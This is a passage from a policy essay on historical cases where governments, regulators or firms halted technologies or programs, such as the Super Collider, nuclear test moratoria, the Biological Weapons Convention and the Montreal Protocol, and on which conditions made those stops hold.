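The Superconducting Super Collider was a 54-mile underground ring in Texas where physicists planned to smash protons together. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. That February, GAO auditors reported that it was over budget and behind schedule.

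In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). The same week, it kept NASA's planned space station by one vote, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). The station had also suffered large overruns, so overruns alone cannot explain why the House voted to end only the collider.

The Senate voted 57 to 42 in September to keep the collider, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296*. Negotiators then put $640 million for it in the final bill, so the collider's opponents in the House had to defeat that bill. A supporter of the collider tried to avoid a direct vote by sending the bill back to the negotiators without instructions, but lost 264 to 159, according to AIP. The House then voted 282 to 143 to send it back with orders to end the project. The Senate gave in,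 89 to 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*, and the $640 million went to closing out the project's contracts.

President Clinton reluctantly signed the bill that cancelled the super collider, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). The government had spent about $2 billion and finished a fifth of the project.

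Returning members opposed the collider by a wide margin, so it would have lost even without the new members' votes. Some observers blamed the defeat on newly elected members who had promised to cut spending, and AIP reports that 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed the collider.

Some physicists had also opposed the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, hoping that the money would go to other research. According to the American Physical Society's *October 1993*, other areas of physics received no extra money. The main beneficiary was the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, which became the only candidate for the next machine of this kind, according to CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled*. American physicists joined the Geneva project, and in 2012 physicists there found the Higgs boson, a particle the Texas machine was also meant to look for. The Geneva collider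 was designed for about a third of the energy planned in Texas.

### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Total Information Awareness to develop software that would search huge collections of records for signs of terrorist plots. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts funding for the research at $317 million over three years. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser known for the Iran-Contra scandal, ran the office in charge.

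Privacy groups and journalists warned about the program in late 2002. The Pentagon responded by creating two oversight boards, but in early 2003 Congress imposed its own conditions. InternetNews' *Budget Panel Bans Funding for Data Mining Program* reports that funding would stop unless the administration explained the program's effect on civil liberties within 90 days. The Pentagon sent Congress the report in May. In July senators learned that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market for bets on events such as assassinations, and he resigned soon afterwards.

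In September 2003 Congress banned spending on the TIA program and ordered the office that ran it closed immediately, according to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003). The ban was one section of a defence spending bill that passed easily.

The same section allowed work to continue on tools for "counterterrorism foreign intelligence", as the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows. A classified annex described the tools. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead* explains that the money moved to a secret intelligence budget and that agencies could not use these tools inside the United States. DARPA kept four small projects, including automatic translation, according to Fox News' *Pentagon terror surveillance project sharply trimmed*.

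The cancellation of Total Information Awareness was therefore at least partly a transfer. Congress stopped a public program, but some of its tools continued where outsiders could not criticize them. The cancellation may also have removed a safeguard. In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, Slate cited former officials and reported that the program's research on protecting privacy was not part of the work that moved.

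### Cancellations by the military services

The Army and Navy each cancelled a program in 2025 without waiting for Congress to cut its funding. The Army had planned to spend more than $4 billion on the M10 Booker, an armoured vehicle with a large gun to support infantry. It meant to buy 362 to 504 vehicles and had spent at least $1 billion building them, according to Army Times' *Dead on arrival* (2025). On June 11, the Army ended production for its own convenience, citing "current world events", according to the U.S. Army's *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025).

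About 80 vehicles existed by then. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that in the past the service would have kept buying them because of the money already spent, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Army had finished operational tests only in April, according to *M10 Booker*, by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E). Driscoll was explaining the cancellation by early May, so the office's final assessment probably had little to do with it.

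In November 2025 the U.S. Navy cancelled four of the six Constellation-class frigates it had ordered. The ship was supposed to be a modestly modified version of an existing European design, but it had become heavier and more expensive and had fallen behind schedule, according to Axios' *U.S. Navy secretary's "strategic shift" sinks four frigates* (2025). GAO auditors had warned in 2024 that the Navy had started building before it finished the design. The Navy secretary, John Phelan, said each frigate cost 80% as much as a destroyer and had 60% of its capability.

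The Congressional Research Service reports that work on the first two ships continued and that the Navy wanted 50 to 65 frigates of a new type. The cancellation is closer to a restructuring, because the Navy replaced one frigate program with another that may be much larger.

### The moon program that outlived its cancellation

NASA's Constellation program, begun under President George W. Bush, was meant to return astronauts to the Moon. In 2009 an expert committee led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, concluded that the program could not succeed on its budget. In February 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on the program, President Obama proposed cancelling it.

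Congress had already barred NASA from closing Constellation without its approval. In September 2010 it passed a law requiring NASA to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System, and to keep developing Constellation's crew capsule, Orion. The law also required NASA to use existing contracts where practicable. NASA also converted a mobile launch tower from Constellation, according to ArcaMax.

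NASA's inspector general estimated that each early mission of the Space Launch System rocket would cost $4.1 billion and called the costs "unsustainable", according to New Space Economy. In 2025 the White House proposed retiring the rocket after its third flight, but Congress provided money for a fourth and fifth.

According to CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?*, NASA cancelled a new upper stage and more powerful versions of its Space Launch System rocket in February 2026. It kept the basic version, which sent four astronauts around the Moon on its second flight that April. NASA plans to use this version again for a test flight in mid-2027 and a moon landing no earlier than 2028. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) describes the preparations for the test flight.

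### Funders and checking bodies

Congress got its way in all six of these disagreements with a president:

| Dispute | President | Congress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | For | Against | Ended |
| Clinch River, 1977–1980 | Against | For | Continued |
| Clinch River, 1983 | For | Against | Ended |
| Super Collider, 1993 | For | Against | Ended |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | For | Against | Ended, with parts transferred |
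| Constellation moon program, 2010 | Against | For | Restructured |

This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that funders stop large programs. The Booker and the frigate suggest that the hypothesis should also include the agency buying the technology, which can often stop a program if Congress does not insist on continuing it. But famous disputes are a biased sample, and most programs get their money every year. Only about 1% of the domestic programs in Berry, Burden and Howell's count ended each year.

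The claim that checking bodies mostly supply the arguments is partly right. Auditors gave opponents useful figures on the breeder and the collider. Outside scientists and campaigners did much of the same work on the airliner and the surveillance program, so a formal checking body was not essential. Good arguments were not enough to stop a program. Nixon's reviewers opposed the airliner more than a year before Congress did, and the inspector general's criticism has not ended the Space Launch System. Most weapons that exceed the Nunn-McCurdy cost limits survive the review that follows.

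A funder may have little choice, though, when a checker's evidence is strong enough. Pfizer paid for the torcetrapib trial and made its own decision to abandon the drug, but it did so immediately after the independent monitors reported the deaths.

All the programs in the table also depended on public money, so it is unsurprising that funders decided their fate. The German breeder reactor at Kalkar is a better test because a regulator opposed it while the federal government wanted it. Builders finished the plant in 1985 at a cost of about 7 billion marks, but the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which was responsible for licensing it, would not let it start.

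The state's leaders had turned against breeder reactors, so they were not neutral reviewers. In 1990 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the federal government could give the state binding instructions on the licence. By then the plant had been idle for five years and was still costing money. The federal government and its industrial partners abandoned the project in 1991. The funders made the final decision, but the state regulator had made it much more expensive to continue.

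## International bans and test moratoria

Congress ended the American supersonic airliner program in 1971, but it could not stop Concorde or the Soviet Tu-144. This limit hardly mattered for an airliner. But a government that gives up a weapon alone may put itself in danger, and nobody has the authority to order its rivals to stop too.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals each score 3 if both stop and 1 if both continue. If only one stops, it scores 0 and the other scores 4. Each rival scores higher by continuing, whether the other stops (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0), so both continue and each scores 1.

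Verification can change this. Suppose both sides agree to stop, and each will resume if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 1 if it is caught in time and 4 if it isn't, so if the chance of being caught in time is p, it can expect 4 − 3p. Honesty is worth 3, so cheating is the better choice only if p is below one third. If continuing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, p would have to be at least 78% to deter cheating. If continuing alone were worth less than 3, neither side would want to cheat even without inspectors.

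### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The fallout alarmed people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that the underground estimate was based largely on a single test.

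President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries hurried to finish tests before that date. The Soviet Union was still testing a few days into the talks. Eisenhower complained about this in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) but kept to the American halt.

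The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It asked for about 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three. If there were 100 such tremors a year and five were secret tests, inspecting 20 of them at random would have had a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, and inspecting three would have had a 14% chance. Inspectors would have had better odds if they chose the most suspicious tremors.

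Some American officials, including Secretary of State Christian Herter, would have accepted an imperfect verification system because it could still discourage cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried about letting inspectors in because, as he later wrote, they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

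Eisenhower's formal commitment not to test expired at the end of 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. The pause lasted 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States tested underground two weeks later, and the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

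The Soviet Union prepared in secret but broke the moratorium openly, so better control posts would not have saved it. In a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official estimated that the Soviet Union had been preparing the logistics since the spring of 1961 and had worked vigorously on new designs since 1958.

### The partial ban of 1963

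In 1963 the same three countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect one another's explosions from a distance. Underground tests, which had caused the dispute over inspectors, stayed legal. The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere and moved their testing programs underground. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

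France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. No signatory is known to have tested in the atmosphere since 1963, although some experts suspect that a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was a secret test.

The signatories committed smaller violations of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which also banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. In January 1965 American aircraft and ground stations picked up debris from a Soviet test, but the Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. In 1970 Canadian authorities detected a cloud from a test in Nevada. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between the superpowers not to publicize such leaks. Both wanted to keep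 testing underground, so neither punished the other for the violations it detected.

### The American moratorium since 1992

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991, while the White House was still planning underground tests. The House of Representatives passed a one-year halt to testing in 1992, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and the Senate's sponsors revised it to win over James Exon, a hawkish Democrat. The final version stopped tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more for limited purposes such as safety, and banned them after September 1996. President George H. W. Bush objected to the ban but signed the spending bill that contained it, which also funded the Super Collider in Texas. President Clinton carried out none of the 15 permitted tests.

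The U.S. legal ban on underground nuclear tests is weak today. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the law bans these tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" after a 1996 cutoff. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. On a plain reading, the ban lapsed then, and the United States has since refrained from testing as a matter of policy.

The United States has given up relatively little by refraining from full nuclear tests. It had already conducted more than 1,000 before it stopped, and it now maintains its weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

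In 1996 countries finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. But Floyd (2026), who heads the treaty's organization, told diplomats in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* that there were more than 2,000 tests in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen announced tests in the thirty years since. North Korea conducted the last announced test in 2017.

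The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization already runs 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities (CTBTO, 2026). These facilities can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more anywhere in the world. Identifying smaller ones might require an on-site inspection, which the treaty allows only after it enters into force.

On October 30, 2025, President Trump said the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

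In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests. The monitoring network had recorded two tiny tremors that day, 12 seconds apart, but neither it nor Norway's seismological institute could establish the cause. American officials put the explosion at 10 tons, far below what the network can reliably identify. They say China muffled it by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test could look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

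A small nuclear test would help a country less than a full-sized one. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies, explosions under 100 tons are useful for safety checks and some simple low-yield weapons, while larger ones, up to a kiloton, could help develop better designs. The monitoring network is therefore weakest at identifying the tests that would help a cheating country least, but a muffled test of several hundred tons might be valuable and still go unidentified.

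In October 2026 the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The association, which supports the treaty, argues for better verification instead. Its director, Kimball (2025), wants the five established nuclear powers to hold technical talks on how to reassure one another about their old test sites. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it.

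*The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the United States had not resumed nuclear testing as of October 2026. In September, Russia's foreign ministry said it was still observing its moratorium, according to the state broadcaster RT. That month, American scientists set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). On November 19, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The moratorium on large explosions is still holding after 34 years, but there is dispute over whether the smallest ones have stopped.

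### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The country had been making them since the Second World War and had a large research centre in Maryland and a factory in Arkansas. Over the next few years it destroyed its stocks and limited its research to defence.

In prisoner's dilemma terms, Nixon's advisers saw little advantage in continuing to develop biological weapons while other countries stopped. Germs act slowly and spread unpredictably, and the United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy, so American research might eventually have helped America's enemies.

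The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Inspections would have been difficult anyway. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test, but a factory growing anthrax may look from outside like one making vaccines, and it uses much of the same equipment. A government can also destroy its stocks and grow new ones from a small sample. Whether work with dangerous germs breaks the convention therefore depends on intent. The convention allows such work for peaceful or protective purposes, so a cheating country can claim to have one.

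The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, but within about two years of signing it had begun a huge expansion of its own weapons program. Much of the work took place in a network called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people. Former participants have said they believed the United States was still making biological weapons. Nixon's public renunciation had not convinced them, and they had no inspectors' reports to check it against.

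In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. The evidence for a biological weapons program became much stronger in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program and ordered it to stop. American and Russian scientists later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

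The Soviet Union had therefore violated the treaty for its first 17 years. Russia has never fully opened its military laboratories to foreigners, and the State Department still accuses it of keeping an offensive program.

The American renunciation seems to have lasted 57 years, despite a lapse. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison that Nixon's orders required it to destroy. The amount was tiny, but the government had failed to notice it for five years.

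Iraq offers some evidence that inspectors can find biological weapons programs. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported tons of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept searches that no great power would allow. Countries went on negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheaters.

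### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

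Only a few parties had to agree to the Montreal Protocol at first. A small number of companies in the United States, western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union made most of the world's CFCs. The protocol could take effect once 11 parties accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Every UN member has belonged to it since 2009.

CFC producers had fought regulation for years. DuPont, the largest, began to support international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell substitutes, often at higher prices. The Montreal Protocol ended production of CFCs, but the industries that had used them, such as refrigeration and air conditioning, continued.

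The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, exporting to them. As more countries joined, a country outside the treaty would lose customers and suppliers. In the prisoner's dilemma, this loss lowers the score for continuing alone.

Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the switch. The fund has since spent billions of dollars on things like new equipment for refrigerator factories. When Russia admitted in the 1990s that it could not meet its deadline, foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC plants, which stopped production in 2000.

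As evidence of the damage grew, the members tightened the schedule. The protocol allows them to speed up cuts by a qualified majority vote, which binds every member without new ratifications. Rich countries had to end nearly all CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. World production fell from about a million tons a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing. The UN reports an overall reduction of about 99% in ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

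Governments report those production figures, but scientists can check them by measuring CFCs in the air. CFCs last for decades and spread around the world, so stations far from any factory can detect them. In 2018 the American chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Campaigners found foam manufacturers in China who admitted using it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan then showed that about half of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government announced inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 emissions had dropped back.

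The substitutes caused a different problem. Many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those as well.

### Why the ozone ban held better than the germ ban

| Agreement | Parties that mattered | How outsiders could detect cheating | What the parties gave up | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | 3 | Control posts proposed but never built as a joint system | All nuclear tests | 34 months |
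| Partial test ban, 1963 | 3, with France and China outside | Fallout and distant sensors | Tests above ground, under water and in space | 63 years, apart from leaks |
| US test moratorium, 1992 | 5 established nuclear powers, later also India, Pakistan and North Korea | Worldwide sensors, no inspections | Underground tests | 34 years |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Chiefly the US and the Soviet Union | Defectors, accidents and spying | A weapon the US valued little | Broken from the start by the Soviet Union |
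| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few producers, later China and India | Trade records and air samples | Chemicals with substitutes | 37 years in force, with one large known breach |

The Montreal Protocol differs from the Biological Weapons Convention in at least four ways. The chemicals it bans escape into air that anyone can sample, while germs stay in the laboratory. Chemical companies had other products to sell, but Soviet generals had been promised no substitute for their weapons. Countries outside the protocol lost trade, while a country that secretly broke the convention lost nothing unless others could prove the violation. Poorer countries also received money to comply with the protocol.

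The cases differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which difference mattered most. Differences within each case are more informative. In 1963 the same three rivals banned the tests they could detect from afar but not the ones they couldn't, which is good evidence that verification limits what rivals will agree to. The United States largely kept to the biological weapons ban even though the treaty provided no inspectors, so detection matters less when a government sees little value in what it gives up. The Soviet Union saw more value in the weapons and broke the same treaty.

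The CFC-11 episode suggests that substitutes and detection serve different purposes. Substitutes left few people with a reason to cheat, but some foam makers still used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Air samples revealed the cheating, and a government that had more to lose than the foam makers did then acted.

Detecting violations is not enough to stop them, though. The superpowers ignored each other's radioactive leaks. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and admitted the convention's inspectors, but UN-backed investigators found that Syrian forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

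Three famous cases can suggest why bans hold, but they can't provide a success rate. They are also biased toward discovered violations. The Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success in 1978, and a ban that is being secretly broken today would look like one too.

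## Conditions that real stops had in common

The table compares sixteen of the stops described so far. Some were pauses, and one was partly a transfer. The third column shows whether each activity would have ended if nobody had acted. Programs that survived even though people had the power to end them, such as the Sentinel missile and the Space Launch System, help test which conditions matter.

| Stop | Who decided | Stop by default? | Substitute | Sacrifice | Visible harm | Who had to comply | How long it held |
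|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | 3 governments | No | None | All nuclear tests | Fallout | 3 governments | 34 months |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 3 governments | No | Underground tests | Small | Fallout | 3 governments | 63 years, apart from leaks |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | President Nixon | No | Nuclear weapons | Small | None | 1 government | 57 years |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | Yes | Slower jets | Two unfinished prototypes | Feared only | 1 program | Never resumed |
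| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists | No | Other experiments | A few months' work | Feared only | A few laboratories | 7 months |
| Pipe-stress shutdowns, 1979 | NRC | No | Other power plants | Months of output | None | Owners of 5 reactors | 10 weeks or more |
| Clinch River breeder, 1983 | Congress | Yes | Ordinary reactors | An unfinished plant | None | 1 program | Never resumed |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | NRC | No | Other power plants | About $250 million | Negligence, no accident | 1 company | 2 years |
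| CFCs, 1987 | Governments | No | New chemicals | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | Ozone loss | A few producers at first | 37 years in force |
| Kalkar breeder, 1991 | State regulator, then funders | Yes | Ordinary reactors | A finished plant | None | 1 program | Never resumed |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Congress, then presidents | No | Computer models | Small | Little | 1 government at first | 34 years |
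| Super Collider, 1993 | Congress | Yes | Geneva collider | A machine one fifth built | None | 1 program | Never resumed |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Congress | Yes | Secret programs | Small | Feared only | 1 program | Partly transferred |
| Torcetrapib, 2006 | Pfizer | No | Other cholesterol drugs | A hoped-for leading product | Deaths in the trial | 1 company | Never resumed |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | White House | No | Other research | 11 projects delayed | Accidents, no outbreak | Federal grantees | 38 months |
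| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | No | Single mirror molecules | Small | Feared only | A few laboratories | 2 years so far |

### Defaults, visible harm and small numbers

Five of the sixteen activities would have ended if nobody had acted, because they needed a licence or another year's money. Somebody had to intervene to stop the other eleven, so a stop is possible even when an activity would continue by default. Activities also often continue when the default is for them to end. By law, weapons programs over the Nunn-McCurdy limits and Texas agencies at their sunset dates end unless someone acts to continue them, but they usually survive.

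The base closure commissions are the best evidence that defaults can matter, since many bases closed after the default changed even though members of Congress still defended them. A default to stop probably helps most where the people deciding already want an activity to end but its defenders can block them. It probably helps less in Texas, where legislators mostly want to keep the agencies they review.

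Only four of the stops came after clear harm: the two agreements on nuclear tests, the CFC ban and Pfizer's decision. Harm also doesn't always lead to a stop. The nuclear powers kept testing for four years after fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing crew. Several countries have banned nuclear power but kept burning coal, even though coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mainly through air pollution, and nuclear power kills about 0.03. These figures appear in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

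Nine of the stops needed only one company, program or government to comply, which made them easier. A small number of parties makes an agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to keep it. Three governments could not keep the 1958 moratorium going for three years, and the Biological Weapons Convention failed although only two countries mattered much. The CFC ban, by contrast, grew to cover every member of the UN.

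### What the decision-makers lose and whom they can reach

Only the 1958 moratorium offered no substitute. This is weaker evidence that substitutes matter than it seems, because almost anything has a substitute if the term is defined loosely. Britain and France continued with Concorde although their passengers could take the same slower jets as Americans, and some Chinese foam makers kept using CFC-11 despite the legal alternatives. A substitute helps by reducing what people lose when they stop, so it is better to look at that loss directly.

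The size of the loss matters less than who bears it. The Peach Bottom shutdown was expensive for the plant's owner, but the regulator that ordered it lost nothing. A defense secretary who cancels a missile, by contrast, gives up something the department wants. In nearly all the long-lasting stops in the table, the people deciding gave up little that they still valued. Pfizer bore the loss of torcetrapib itself, but the deaths had destroyed most of the drug's value before the company decided.

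This condition can easily become circular, because if Congress keeps a program, one can always say afterwards that its members must have valued it. To avoid that, someone has to estimate before the decision what would be lost by stopping. In a few cases people did. DuPont knew how little of its revenue came from CFCs, and Nixon's advisers had judged biological weapons to be of little military use.

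Decision-makers also need control over everyone who could continue the activity. Congress, for example, had no control over Concorde. Where nobody has such control, people need a way to detect cheating, which was easier for the biologists of 1974 because their field was small. The United States could give up biological weapons without controlling other countries because it was willing to stop alone.

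Even when an institution has the power to end a program and little to lose by doing so, someone has to want the stop enough to work for it, as Senator Proxmire did for years with the supersonic airliner. Congress controlled the mohair subsidy, and most members had nothing to lose by ending it, but they also had little to gain. A change of party control often brings to power people who want a program stopped and will work for it.

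That leaves three conditions: the decision-makers lose little, they can control or observe everyone who matters, and somebody pushes for the stop. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews a different set of bans, none of which worked perfectly, and reaches a similar list. Bans can work when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail against things that people badly want and can make cheaply in private, such as recreational drugs and file-sharing software. Sandberg thinks the ban on human reproductive cloning has held simply because hardly anyone wants a clone.

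*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that arms control works better when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, and when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Blinding lasers met both conditions fairly well, and governments agreed to ban them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors, so the line was less clear than it looked.

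Timing may matter as well. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case studies, argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop it spreading, because copying is easier than inventing. The airliner, the collider and mirror bacteria all fit this pattern. But CFCs were already in refrigerators around the world when governments phased them out, so acting early isn't essential.

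### Maas's catalogue of restraint

Most of the sixteen stops are famous. Maas has also looked for obscure cases and lists about 160 candidates for technological delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need much more analysis.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay describes some technology projects that were stopped. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust. A Soviet committee ended an early plan for a national computer network. In the early 1990s DARPA closed a ten-year program to develop machines that think, and moved the money to more practical computing.

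The reasons for stopping vary widely. Some governments worried about risks or treaty commitments, while others had bureaucratic feuds. Some of the cases are only delays, and in a few of those nobody decided anything. For example, weavers went without the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, for about five thousand years because nobody had thought of it.

Maas concludes that restraint, though imperfect, has been more common than one would expect if states simply followed their interests. That is harder to establish than a long list of cases, because one would have to know each state's interests, and in many of these cases giving up the technology may have served them.

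### Three valuable technologies that people resisted

AI Impacts tried to address this problem by choosing technologies with a large apparent payoff. It defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where someone could expect to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The three cases Heninger studied were nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

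This form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the total, and the rest would go to other countries.

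Scientists hardly published on solar geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning chemist, broke the taboo. Output rose from one or two papers a year to more than 50 in 2009. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult because most climate scientists opposed them, funding agencies followed the scientists' advice, and environmental groups campaigned against the few that researchers proposed. Harvard scientists suspended a balloon test in Sweden in 2021 after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, objected. They gave up the project in 2024.

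This restraint has weakened. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports that in April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulfur dioxide over Mexico. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments, and another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million.

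Nuclear power is the strongest of the three cases because countries with access to the same technology made opposite choices. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, after a referendum, and Germany closed its last in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The gain from avoiding accidents and waste was about $0.2 billion a year.

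The American estimate is less reliable. AI Impacts assumes that with lighter regulation, nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. Moving a fifth of the country's electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year, as well as up to 20,000 lives. Replacing natural gas would save almost nothing in direct costs, and gas has already taken over much of coal's share, so the country is probably forgoing well under $16 billion a year today.

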